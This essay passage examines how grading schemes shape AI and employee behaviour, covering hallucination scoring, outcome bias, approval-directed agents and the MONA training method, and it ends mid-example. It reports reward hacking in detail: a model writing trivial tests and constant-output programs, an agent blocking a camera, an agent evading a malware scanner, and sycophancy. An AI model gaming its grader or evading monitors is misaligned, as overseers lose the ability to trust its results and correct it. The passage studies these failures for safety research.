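With the bonus at 80, the employee refuses a gamble that would bring the employer 20 more on average. This can happen even when both are neutral about risk, because refusing the gamble maximizes the employee's average pay.

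### Grades that reward guessing

An exam that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else works like the bonus at 120, since leaving a question blank is safe but never earns anything. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models state with confidence, partly to this kind of scoring. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so under the usual scoring a guess earns about 0.003 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

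Their remedy is to subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is a confidence threshold stated in the question. A right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" still earns 0. If the model has probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is above *t*.

| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Score if 30% sure | Score if 60% sure | Score if 80% sure | Score if 95% sure |
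| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.80 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

Scoring rules can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose both know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. One admits that it doesn't know the other 40, while the other guesses and gets four of them right. Under the usual scoring, which counts only correct answers, the guesser wins 64 to 60. If each error also subtracts a point, the guesser's 36 errors reduce its score to 28, and the model that admitted not knowing wins with 60.

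Some national exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers and disclosed this in their instructions. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions in AI tests to state the confidence threshold above which a model should answer. A model could then answer whenever its confidence is above the stated threshold and abstain otherwise, so one model can be best at every threshold. If the penalty is hidden, the model has to use some level of caution that may not be the one the test rewards.

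Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave at most partial credit. This survey shows what the benchmarks reward, but not how much hallucination the scoring causes, since developers may train their models on other grades. Kalai and colleagues also argue that hallucinations begin before any grading, while the model is learning from text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. In their account, right-or-wrong scoring mainly explains why later training fails to remove hallucinations.

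*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence from changing the grade: models were trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely lowering performance, particularly in larger models.

A penalty can still fail if the model misjudges its chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a version of the threshold rule in which, at a threshold of 85%, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. It cautions that the rule supplies an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model can accurately estimate its probability of success. Suppose a model is 90% confident in its answers to a group of questions but gets only about 70% of them right. At a threshold of 75%, it will answer them and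 lose points on average. Training could correct this, but only if the model can distinguish those questions from others on which its confidence is justified.

Many models still guess often. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the firm Artificial Analysis, introduced a factual test covering more than 40 topics. All but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly. In October 2026, the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so newer scores are not comparable with the 2025 scores.

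Differences between models on this measure do not isolate the effect of grading, because the models also differ in size, training text and much else. A model with a lower rate can still give more false answers. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly and guesses on half of the rest gets 10% of all questions wrong, while one that answers 40% correctly and guesses on a quarter of the rest gets 15% wrong.

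### Caution learned from early bad luck

An agent can become cautious even if its grade rises in exact proportion to the result, because it learns nothing more about an option once it stops trying it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as information restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and afterwards avoids cold ones too.

Suppose 1,000 agents choose repeatedly between a safe option that always pays 10 and a risky one that pays 25 or 0 with equal probability, or 12.5 on average. Each agent tries the risky option first and stays with it as long as its own average from that option is at least 10. On average, the run goes like this:

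- After the first try, 500 agents have received 0 and switch to the safe option for good.
- After the second try, nobody else switches, because the remaining agents have averaged at least 12.5.
- After the third try, the 125 agents who won once and then lost twice have averaged 8.3, so they switch.
- After the sixth try, about 31 more switch.

In the long run, about 750 of the 1,000 agents settle on the safe option, although all of them would earn more from the risky one. An agent that overrates the risky option keeps taking it and discovers the mistake, but an agent that underrates it stops taking it and so never finds out. The safe option always gives the same return, so agents can't misjudge it because of good or bad luck. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to learners who keep trying a disappointing option, but less often.

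Denrell and March offer this as an alternative to explaining caution by traits such as risk aversion or an unwillingness to change. The 750 agents avoid the risky option because they hold a false belief about it, not because they dislike risk, so changing how results translate into grades would be the wrong remedy. The overseer could instead make them try the risky option occasionally, or tell them what results it would have given.

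Language models trained on groups of sampled answers could develop the same problem. If a bold kind of answer does badly at first and its probability falls to 1 in 1,000, a group of 16 samples will include it only about 1.6% of the time. Training then has few chances to raise that probability, even if such answers do well on average.

### People who reward luck

A human overseer may try to grade the decision itself and still let luck influence the grade. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusably wrong) to 3 (clearly right). In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could expect to live to 65 without a bypass operation or to 70 after one, but the operation kills 8% of patients. The students knew these odds, so they learned nothing more about the quality of the decision from the result. Across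 all the matched cases, they still rated decisions 0.70 points higher on average when the result was good.

Raters often have good reason to consider results. If a doctor knows things about a patient that the rater does not, the patient's death is some evidence that the doctor decided badly. Baron and Hershey tried to rule this out by giving the raters all the relevant information. Seven of the eight students they asked afterwards said that results shouldn't count, but all seven showed the bias too.

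The original sample was small, and each student rated both versions of a case, so some remembered their first rating and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version.

| Who decided to operate | Study | Rating after success | Rating after death | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
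| Physician | 1988 | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Physician | 2023 | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
| Patient | 1988 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Patient | 2023 | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

In the replication, the differences were 1.10 standard deviations for physicians and 0.77 for patients, which are large effects. Unlike the students, most of these participants thought they should take the result into account. Only 44 clearly thought they should not, but they too rated successful decisions higher, by 0.64 standard deviations.

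Football provides a test outside the laboratory. In *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, Gauriot and Page (2019) studied shots that hit the goal frame, where a few centimetres decide whether the ball goes in. *Skill vs luck*, an account of the study in The Conversation, reports that 2,387 of these shots went in and 10,679 bounced away. The researchers matched each goal with a miss taken from within 45 centimetres of the same spot and found no visible difference in the players' performance. Under the informativeness principle, the goal should earn no extra credit, but journalists gave the scorers much higher match ratings and coaches gave them more playing time in the next match.

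The extra playing time could make the error last. A coach who benches an unlucky player sees less of him and has fewer chances to correct her low opinion of him, as in the hot stove effect. Early luck also seems to have lasting effects in science. The same article describes a Dutch study in which young researchers who narrowly won a grant were 50% more likely to become professors than those who narrowly missed it, although they did not publish more in the years after the award.

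Company boards reward luck even when they could easily measure it. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001), in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, examined pay at the 51 largest American oil companies from 1977 to 1994. A 1% rise in shareholders' wealth went with a 0.38% rise in the chief executive's pay. When they counted only changes in wealth due to the price of crude oil, which no American executive controls, the figure was 0.35%. They found similar results for exchange rates and industry-wide performance in a broader sample of 792 large companies.

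They considered innocent explanations, such as oil executives becoming more valuable to other firms when oil is expensive. But companies with closer oversight paid less for luck. Each additional large shareholder on the board reduced pay for luck by 23 to 33%, which suggests that some executives had gained influence over their own pay. A simpler explanation may also apply. In the experiments in Hong and Henrich's *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments* (2026), people systematically underestimated the role of chance in success and failure.

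### When luck averages out

Rewarding luck makes grades noisier, but it doesn't necessarily change which choice earns the higher average grade. In the heart case, the operation gives a 92% chance of 15 more years, or 13.8 years on average, compared with 10 years without it. Suppose an overseer grades the doctor by years gained and, because of outcome bias, adds half the difference between the actual result and the average. A success then earns 15.6 and a death earns −6.9. The average grade is still 13.8, so the doctor learns to recommend the operation, though she needs more cases to do so.

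Now suppose the overseer gives no extra reward for successes but takes off an extra 50 points for each death on the operating table. The average grade for operating falls by 4 points to 9.8, just below the 10 for leaving the patient alone. The doctor learns to avoid the operation, although it adds 3.8 years of life on average. The overseer usually can't tell which deaths an operation would have prevented, so those deaths don't correct what the doctor has learned.

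Reward-maximizing agents respond only to the average, but an employee who dislikes risk may choose defensively even if good and bad luck cancel out.

The ratings in the replication would not by themselves make a doctor defensive. Participants blamed physicians more than patients for a death, but deaths are rare. Weighted by the odds of each outcome, the ratings average 1.70 for physicians and 1.69 for patients. A malpractice suit or a dismissal could have a much larger effect than a lower rating.

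However, Baron and Hershey's ratings of money gambles favour caution. In another experiment, 40 people rated choices from −30 to 30 after learning what each option had paid. The following averages are not in the paper; they weight its mean ratings by the odds of each gamble.

| Safe option | Gamble | Average value of the gamble | Average rating for the safe choice | Average rating for the gamble |
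| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $200 | 80% chance of $300 | $240 | 10.5 | 4.7 |
| $100 | 50% chance of $200 | $100 | 15.3 | −3.0 |
| $20 | 10% chance of $200 | $20 | 14.0 | −3.6 |

An agent trained on these ratings would always take the safe option, even in the first row, where it gives up $40 on average. Much of this caution probably comes from the raters' own dislike of gambling. In the first row they gave 7.5 to someone who gambled and won, but 9.3 to someone who took the sure $200 and then learned that the gamble would have paid $300. Nobody rated the choices without knowing the results, so we can't separate this dislike from an extra penalty for bad luck.

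Researchers once thought that executives faced the opposite asymmetry. In the oil companies, average pay moved in the same direction as the oil price in 12 years out of 17, and in each of the other five years the price fell while pay rose. An executive who shares in lucky gains but not in unlucky losses has reason to take more risk. Later evidence considerably weakens the case that pay is asymmetric in this way. Daniel, Li and Naveen (2020), in *Symmetry in Pay for Luck*, tested more than 200 ways of analysing American executives' pay from 1992 to 2014. Fewer than 3% gave statistically significant evidence that pay responded less to bad luck than to good. They reproduced the asymmetry that earlier researchers had reported, but it disappeared in data from 2002 to 2014 and after small changes to the method. Luck therefore does seem to affect what boards pay executives, but probably in both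 directions.

### Training a language model's attitude to risk

Recent experiments deliberately change language models' attitudes to risk. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) compares three ways of doing so: rewording the prompt, adding examples to it, and changing the model itself through further training on multiple-choice questions about financial, economic and operational risks.

An overseer can also build caution into the grade by giving more weight to the worst results. One measure, conditional value at risk, is the average over the worst share of results, where the overseer chooses the size of that share. The project that yields 220 or 20 averages 120 over all results but 95 over the worst 80%, which is lower than the 100 from the safe project. An agent graded this way would take the risky project only if the overseer counted more than the worst 83% of results.

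Earlier methods fixed this share before training, so a developer who wanted a more cautious model had to train another one. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model whose users can set its level of caution while it runs. They aimed to prevent rare but severely harmful responses, which have little effect on an ordinary average. On several benchmarks, the model adapted to the different risk levels.

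*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) found that such caution can carry over to choices that nobody graded, at least when developers train a model towards a described set of traits. Qwen and Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters became risk-averse in settings unlike those in their training. The amount of training text mattered far more than any other factor tested. The paper leaves open whether the resulting preferences are coherent enough for people to buy the models' cooperation, which would require a model to prefer a modest sure payment to a gamble on something larger.

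Character training teaches an attitude to risk directly, whereas a bonus teaches it as a side effect of grading results. To test this, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same gambles, grading one by its yield and the other by a bonus for yields above a threshold. They could then offer both copies ungraded choices in an unrelated field, such as medicine, and see whether the copy trained on the bonus takes more risks.

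## Grading actions by what the overseer expects of them

An overseer who grades an action before its results arrive cannot reward luck, but she must rely on her own forecast. The agent therefore learns to do what she expects to work. Oesterheld proved that when the overseer sees only the action, her decision theory determines what the agent does. Her beliefs about drugs or computer code determine its actions in much the same way.

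### Approval-directed agents

Some researchers want agents to choose actions by how the overseer would judge them. Paul Christiano's proposal on Arbital describes an agent that estimates how highly the overseer would rate each available action if she considered it at length, and then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Because the agent predicts her ratings, she doesn't have to rate every action herself, and one person can oversee many agents at once.

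Christiano accepts that the weaker of the two, agent or overseer, limits the quality of the decisions. Suppose a chess program could win in twelve moves by sacrificing its queen. It won't play the sacrifice if it never considers it, or if the overseer would take it for a blunder. The agent may fall well short of the limit set by the weaker of the two. Suppose that, out of 100 good moves, the program would find 80 and the overseer would approve of 70. At most 70 moves meet both conditions, but there could be as few as 50, because she might have approved of all 20 that the program misses.

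One way to raise the ceiling is to have the agent predict what the overseer would say after hours of thought, with assistants and powerful computers to help her. This is possible because the ratings are hypothetical. Another way is to have her rate smaller decisions. She might judge the program's choices about which lines of play to explore next, rather than the sacrifice itself. Thousands of sensible choices could add up to a move she would never have found, because the ceiling then applies to each small choice and not to the game as a whole.

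Christiano also expects mistakes to do less damage than they would in a machine that pursues goals of its own. An overseer who lost interest and rated actions carelessly would get a careless agent, and she would soon notice. An overseer who rates some actions highly because she doesn't understand them is more worrying, since an agent that maximizes her approval may seek those actions out. Christiano answers that the agent's internal decisions, such as what to calculate next, should follow her approval too, and she would not approve of a search for her own errors. Christiano thinks the most important question for further research is probably whether anyone can build an intelligent agent that has no internal goals.

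### How MONA changes the objective

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is a training method based on a similar idea. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues developed it at Google DeepMind (*MONA*, 2025) to deal with reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would reject if she understood it. They were concerned with hacks in which at least two steps are necessary. An overseer may easily miss such a hack because each step can look harmless.

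Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action *a* in situation *s<sub>i</sub>* that maximizes

*r*(*s<sub>i</sub>*, *a*) + E[Σ γ<sup>*j*−*i*</sup> × *r*(*s<sub>j</sub>*, *a<sub>j</sub>*)].

The first term is the immediate reward. The sum adds the rewards from every later step *j*, and the discount factor γ can make distant rewards count for less. MONA replaces the sum with a forecast:

*r*<sup>I</sup>(*s<sub>i</sub>*, *a*) + *r*<sup>A</sup>(*s<sub>i</sub>*, *a*).

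Here *r*<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward and *r*<sup>A</sup> is the approval reward, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. She gives this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent therefore looks only one step ahead (it is "myopic"), but the overseer can consider the distant future when she grades that step (her approval is "non-myopic").

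Suppose the hospital assistant loses 1 point when it orders a scan but gains 5 points later on average, because the scan reveals hidden infections. Ordinary training credits the scan with −1 + 5 = 4 points, so the assistant learns to order it. MONA replaces the 5 points with the later benefit the overseer expects. If she expects 3 points, the scan gets −1 + 3 = 2 points of credit and the assistant still orders it. If she expects only half a point, the scan gets −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 points and the assistant stops ordering it, regardless of how much scans helped earlier patients.

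An overseer with good judgment can train an agent that does better than she does. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each action equals exactly what an expert would go on to earn after it, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert in every situation. This is because the agent compares all the actions available to it, including the one the expert would have taken, and picks the best. A doctor who forgets to order scans, but knows what she would do with the results, could train an assistant that orders them. The agent is then limited by her ability to judge actions, which may be better than her ability to choose them.

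### Which later events the agent has reason to control

The main theorem of Farquhar and colleagues concerns control incentives. An agent has a control incentive on some part of the world if it could earn more reward by controlling that part directly. This requires a chain of arrows in the causal diagram from the agent's action, through that part of the world, to something the agent's objective includes.

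Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an action changes the next situation, which changes the one after that, and so on to the final reward, so the agent has a control incentive on all later situations and rewards. Under MONA, the agent has a control incentive only on the immediate reward, the overseer's approval and the situation its action directly affects. Later rewards don't count towards the current choice, so the agent gains nothing by acting now to secure them.

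The theorem applies only if the approval does not depend on later events. If the overseer waits to see the next situation before she approves, the diagram gains an arrow from that situation to her grade, and the incentive returns. The agent also still has an incentive to influence the approval, for example by making a poor action sound promising.

Removing an incentive to hack does not guarantee good behavior. An agent may happen to take the first step of a hack because that step also looks good in the short run. It might also hack because of character traits it acquired elsewhere in training.

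### The test-writing experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was given a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program to pass those tests. Another copy of the model graded each test, giving 1 point if the input was valid and the expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these held, and 0 otherwise. The grader did not check whether the tests covered the whole problem. The program's grade was the share of the tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

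The dataset had 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution, which left room for it to improve during training.

Both training methods used the same grades. Ordinary training let the program's score influence how the model wrote tests, while MONA trained the test-writing on the test grades alone. The test grade had a tenth of the weight of the program's grade, so ten correct tests earned 0.1 whether they were thorough or trivial. Suppose the program passes 70% of thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training would then reward writing trivial tests more, while MONA would reward both kinds equally.

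| Tests | Grade for the tests | Grade for the program | Credit for the tests, ordinary training | Credit for the tests, MONA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Trivial | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favors trivial tests by 0.3 points, while MONA gives them no advantage. After about 500 training steps, the model under ordinary training had strongly learned the hack. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Later it settled on programs that always returned one fixed value. Its measured reward was higher than the MONA model's, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests. The pattern held across ten runs of each method.

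Both models received grades for each step, so those grades alone were not enough to prevent the hack. MONA worked because it stopped the later grade from rewarding the earlier step. It could not have stopped a model from passing its tests by copying the expected answers into the program, because that takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues argue that overseers usually find single-step tricks easier to catch. They recommend making each step as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately, but no larger.

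### The camera experiment

To study longer plans, Farquhar and colleagues used a 4-by-4 board with a hole in one corner and two boxes. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move, and the game lasts at most 50 moves. A camera pointed at the hole ends the game when it detects a box falling in. The designers want the agent to deliver one box, but it can block the camera's view with one box and then deliver both. Delivering one box in 10 moves would earn 0.90, while the hack would earn 1.80 if it took 20 moves.

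The approval came from a simulated overseer who wanted exactly one box in the hole. She rated each move by how well an agent that behaved as intended would do from there. Blocking the camera therefore looked to her like a waste of moves, whether or not she knew about the hack.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports final figures from the data DeepMind released and a new test in which the overseer had to learn what to approve. Heath trained two simple models, one to predict whether a move belonged to the intended behavior and the other to predict whether it belonged to the hack, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval.

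| Training | Hacked | Behaved as intended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The bottom row is weak evidence about safety, because that agent failed at the task nearly nine times in ten and so had little opportunity to deliver two boxes. It also trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of Heath's settings had a single run. Longer training might teach the agent the task, or it might bring the hack back. Heath points out that the learned overseer may have been too weak to teach anything.

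Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA prevented the hack only by keeping the agent from discovering it. They started training from an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA removed this behavior in about as many steps as it needed to teach the intended behavior from scratch. This is strong evidence that MONA changes what training rewards, at least on a small board with perfect approval.

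### When approval is noisy

Real overseers make mistakes, so Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval. They also varied the horizon, the number of steps whose real rewards the agent could take into account before relying on the forecast. The fully myopic agent did worse as the noise increased. An agent with a longer horizon could solve the task again, and even when the noise was large, it performed well without hacking at at least one horizon. With too long a horizon, it learned to block the camera.

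A rough calculation shows why noise hurts a myopic agent so much. Moving towards the goal leaves the agent two moves better off than moving away from it, which is worth only 0.02 points. If the overseer's estimate of each resulting position has an independent random error of typically 0.1, the worse move looks better about 44% of the time. An agent that can see a few steps ahead will find the real 1-point reward when the hole is near, which is large enough to stand out despite the noise.

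The agent also hacked more with very noisy approval than with none, though without approval it needed a longer horizon before it could do anything useful. A longer horizon doesn't always make an agent more successful. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a small problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead loses 91.

In the camera task, the researchers could tell which horizons were safe because they knew what the hack was. An overseer who doesn't know how many steps a hack would take has to guess, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend guessing low.

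### Where the approval comes from

If an overseer tries out actions to improve her forecasts, multi-step hacking can return even when the agent optimizes one step at a time. Farquhar and colleagues found this in an experiment on loan applications, where they based the approval on the result that a frozen copy of the model achieved when it finished the task. The agent could no longer coordinate with its own later choices, but it could still set up a hack for the copy to complete.

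They list six ways to construct approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer arrives at her approval | Main drawback |
| --- | --- |
| She predicts how she would finish the task herself after this action | The agent can only take steps that fit a plan she could carry out |
| She predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | The agent can only take steps whose value she can see |
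| She asks a better predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without telling her that a hack produces it |
| She finishes the task herself, in a simulator or in reality, and uses her score | The agent can steer her into completing a hack without noticing |
| She lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
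| She lets the agent finish the task in reality | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be the right one in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments with language models. It restricts the agent less than the first method does, because people can often judge a plan that they could not have devised.

A prediction market, in which traders bet on what will happen, may forecast better than any single overseer, but accurate forecasts can still reward bad actions. Suppose the overseer in the test-writing task uses a market's forecast of the finished program's score as her approval. The traders see ten copies of a trivial test, realize that almost any program can pass it, and correctly bet on a full score. The agent then earns high approval for writing trivial tests, although the overseer would have objected if she had understood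 why the forecast was so high.

The market fails here because it accurately predicts the wrong quantity. It would do better if the bets depended on whether the program passed a separate set of good tests, but an overseer who had such tests could have used them to grade the agent. An overseer who relies on a better-informed forecaster therefore has a principal-agent problem with the forecaster as well as with the agent.

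### What the safety costs

MONA agents will, almost by definition, earn less measured reward than agents that optimize the whole sequence. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the program AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was a blunder, and only later recognized it as brilliant. An overseer grading that move in advance would have marked it down, so a MONA agent would have had great difficulty learning it.

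The winner of a game of Go is always clear, so a strange move that wins is a good move. When the grade can be wrong, a strange strategy with a high score may be a discovery or a hack, and the overseer may be unable to tell which. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend MONA when developers trust neither the measured results nor their own ability to check the agent's steps. In 2025, they thought that systems at the time probably didn't need MONA and that developers should improve their monitoring first.

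They also warn against training an agent to satisfy a weak monitor. Suppose an agent whose task is to make money starts sending ransomware, and a scanner for malicious code penalizes it. Under ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code earns no reward unless the overseer thinks it is a good idea, so the agent has no reason to learn to evade the scanner this way.

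*Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, a forum post on the same approach, is more pessimistic about how much the resulting AI could accomplish. In the version it discusses, an AI may think for hours unobserved, as long as it cannot act on the world in the meantime. The AI then proposes a step, such as sending an email, and auditors sometimes grade the proposal before anyone carries it out. The post suggests that a powerful AI trained this way might be unable to do anything important, but notes that this judgment rests on one view of how future AI will work, which may not apply to language models.

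The same post concedes that auditors would be training the AI to make its proposals look better than they are. The explanations attached to each proposal could gradually become manipulative, and could become disinformation where the auditors cannot check them. Farquhar and colleagues also accept that MONA does not fix sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users at the expense of the truth, because a flattering answer takes only one step. Economists had studied the same behavior in employees decades earlier.

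### Why employees agree with the boss

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that pay meant to make employees work can also make them want to agree with their manager. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* summarizes the situation. A manager needs to know some number, and an employee can investigate it, more accurately with more effort. The manager has a rougher opinion of the number. If nobody will ever learn the true number, she can check the employee's report only against her opinion, so she pays more the closer the report comes to it. Prendergast's employee also has some idea of what the manager thinks.

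A simplified version with invented numbers shows why her view seems more plausible. Suppose the number is the cost of repairing a bridge, in thousands of dollars, and nobody has any other information about it.

- The employee's investigation suggests 100. The average squared error of such investigations is 100, so they are typically off by about 10.
- The manager's own opinion has an average squared error of 400.
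- From her remarks, the employee guesses that her opinion is 120. Such guesses miss her actual opinion with an average squared error of 500.

The employee is paid for predicting the manager's opinion and has two clues to it, the investigation and her remarks. The investigation's result differs from her opinion by its own error plus hers, so its average squared error as a prediction is 100 + 400 = 500. The guess based on her remarks also has an average squared error of 500. Because the clues are equally good, the best-paid report is halfway between them, at 110.

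An honest employee would also give the manager's guess some weight, because it contains information about the bridge. But as an estimate of the true cost, the guess has an average squared error of 400 + 500 = 900, against 100 for the investigation, so it should get only a tenth of the weight. The honest estimate is therefore 102, and the employee adds the other 8 only to agree more closely with the manager.

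In general, the weight that the report gives to the manager's supposed opinion is

*w* = (σ<sub>S</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>²) / (σ<sub>S</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>² + σ<sub>W</sub>²),

where σ<sub>S</sub>², σ<sub>B</sub>² and σ<sub>W</sub>² are the average squared errors of the investigation, the manager's opinion and the employee's guess at that opinion. The honest weight has the same denominator but only σ<sub>S</sub>² on top, so the report always leans too far unless the manager's own opinion is perfect. As the employee gets better at guessing what she thinks, σ<sub>W</sub>² falls towards zero and *w* rises towards 1. A model trained on many thousands of one overseer's grades may know her opinions far better than any employee could, which would make this problem worse.

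The manager cannot fully undo the distortion, even if she knows the formula. She can double the report and subtract her own opinion, but the result still contains the employee's error in guessing what she thinks. An honest report of the investigation would have reduced the average squared error of her estimate from 400 to 80. The distorted report reduces it only to 240, so she loses half the benefit.

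Being able to guess the manager's opinion also weakens the employee's reason to work carefully. Suppose a lazy investigation has an average squared error of 400, compared with 100 for a careful one. If the employee can't guess the manager's opinion, careful work reduces the average squared gap between report and opinion from 800 to 500. If the employee can use a guess as well, careful work reduces the gap only from 308 to 250, so it adds much less to the employee's pay.

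Prendergast concludes that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its employees honest, and that it will probably centralize more of its decisions. In reply, Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) show in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can secure both effort and honesty.

In the bridge example, the manager could ask the employee for two separate numbers, the investigation's result and his guess at her opinion, then average them herself and pay him according to how close the average is to her view. An employee who reports 100 and 120 then earns as much as possible, and the manager learns the result of the investigation. Other pairs with the same average would earn just as much, so this simple version removes the reason to lie but does not penalize lying.

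Removing the reward for looking good may not stop an agent from favouring actions that look good to its overseer. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an adviser who knows how good several projects are and shares the decision-maker's preferences among them, but ignores what she would gain by rejecting them all. When rejection is moderately attractive to the decision-maker, the adviser leans towards recommending projects that look better to her, even when another project would be better for both of them.

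### When watching an expert does harm

Employees may also conform because they want to look competent. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), the economist Andrea Prat distinguished information about an expert's action from information about its consequences. An employer tends to benefit from seeing the consequences, but seeing the action can hurt her because the expert may ignore useful private information and do what people expect of an able expert.

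Suppose an engineer must decide whether to repair a machine or replace it, and repair is the right choice 70% of the time. Half of engineers are able and always diagnose the machine correctly, while the rest are right 60% of the time. Engineers do not know which kind they are. If they all follow their diagnoses, they make the right choice 80% of the time on average.

Suppose the employer sees the choice but never learns whether it was right. Able engineers would choose repair 70% of the time and weak ones 54%, so she would think an engineer who repairs has a 56% chance of being able, compared with 39% for one who replaces. An engineer who cares about her opinion therefore repairs the machine even when the diagnosis favors replacement. Once everybody does this, the choice is right only 70% of the time, and the employer can no longer use it to judge who is able.

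If the employer sees only whether the choice was right, the engineers follow their diagnoses. A right choice raises the chance that she is dealing with an able engineer to 62.5%, and a wrong one lowers it to zero. An engineer whose diagnosis points to replacement has a 63% chance of being right by replacing and a 37% chance by repairing, so replacing gives the engineer a better chance of looking able. In this example, the engineers would still follow their diagnoses if the employer saw both the choice and whether it was right.

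Prat's argument seems to conflict with MONA, which deliberately hides consequences from the overseer. But the two cases differ in how far the overseer can trust the consequences. The agent in the test-writing task could make a broken program count as correct, whereas the engineer cannot do the same with a broken machine.

### Evidence from clinics and factories

*Different Strokes for Different Folks?* (Mohanan, Donato and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that compared the two ways of paying maternity care providers in India. Some contracts paid providers for inputs, meaning the care that guidelines recommend, and others for outputs, meaning the health of mothers and babies. Both types of contract reduced the rate of severe bleeding after birth by similar amounts.

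The averages don't show that providers with advanced qualifications did better than others under the output contracts, where they tried new strategies, but no better under the input contracts. This is what we would expect from Christiano's ceiling, because a contract that pays for recommended care doesn't reward a skilled doctor for knowing more than the guidelines. The guidelines worked just as well for less qualified providers, who may have had little to add to them.

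Ethan Bernstein's *The Transparency Paradox* (2012) reports a similar loss in a large mobile phone factory in China. Managers could see the whole factory floor. Observers who worked on the production lines found that workers had developed better methods but hid them when a manager was near, because following the official method was easier than explaining a departure from it. When Bernstein put curtains around some of the lines, their output rose by roughly 10 to 15%.

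The curtains may have helped in other ways, for instance by reducing distractions, and the experiment covered only a few lines in one factory. The curtains hid the workers' methods, but managers could still count the finished phones, so an improvement showed up in the results even if nobody in charge understood it. An overseer using MONA doesn't include such results in her grades. She marks down any method that looks wrong to her, whether it is a better way to assemble a phone or a way to block a camera, so the agent learns neither.

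The overseer could recover some of the loss by learning more. Go players came to understand AlphaGo's move after the game, and an overseer who had studied it might approve of similar moves. Farquhar and colleagues allow the approval to draw on entire research projects, as long as it doesn't use the actual outcome of the agent's action. But if her research consists mostly of watching which of the agent's strategies score well, her approval will depend on the results, and the agent will again have a reason to influence them.

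## Grading the reasoning

An overseer who reads the agent's reasoning can catch things that the action alone doesn't show. A manager who could see the employee's working might notice where he moved his estimate towards hers. But she then has to judge arguments, so her idea of a good argument affects the grade along with her beliefs about the world. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where graders often disagree about what makes a step correct, even though one would expect them to agree.

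### How a step gets its label

Suppose a bag holds 64 marbles, 16 of them red, and a model has to say what percentage is red. It writes:

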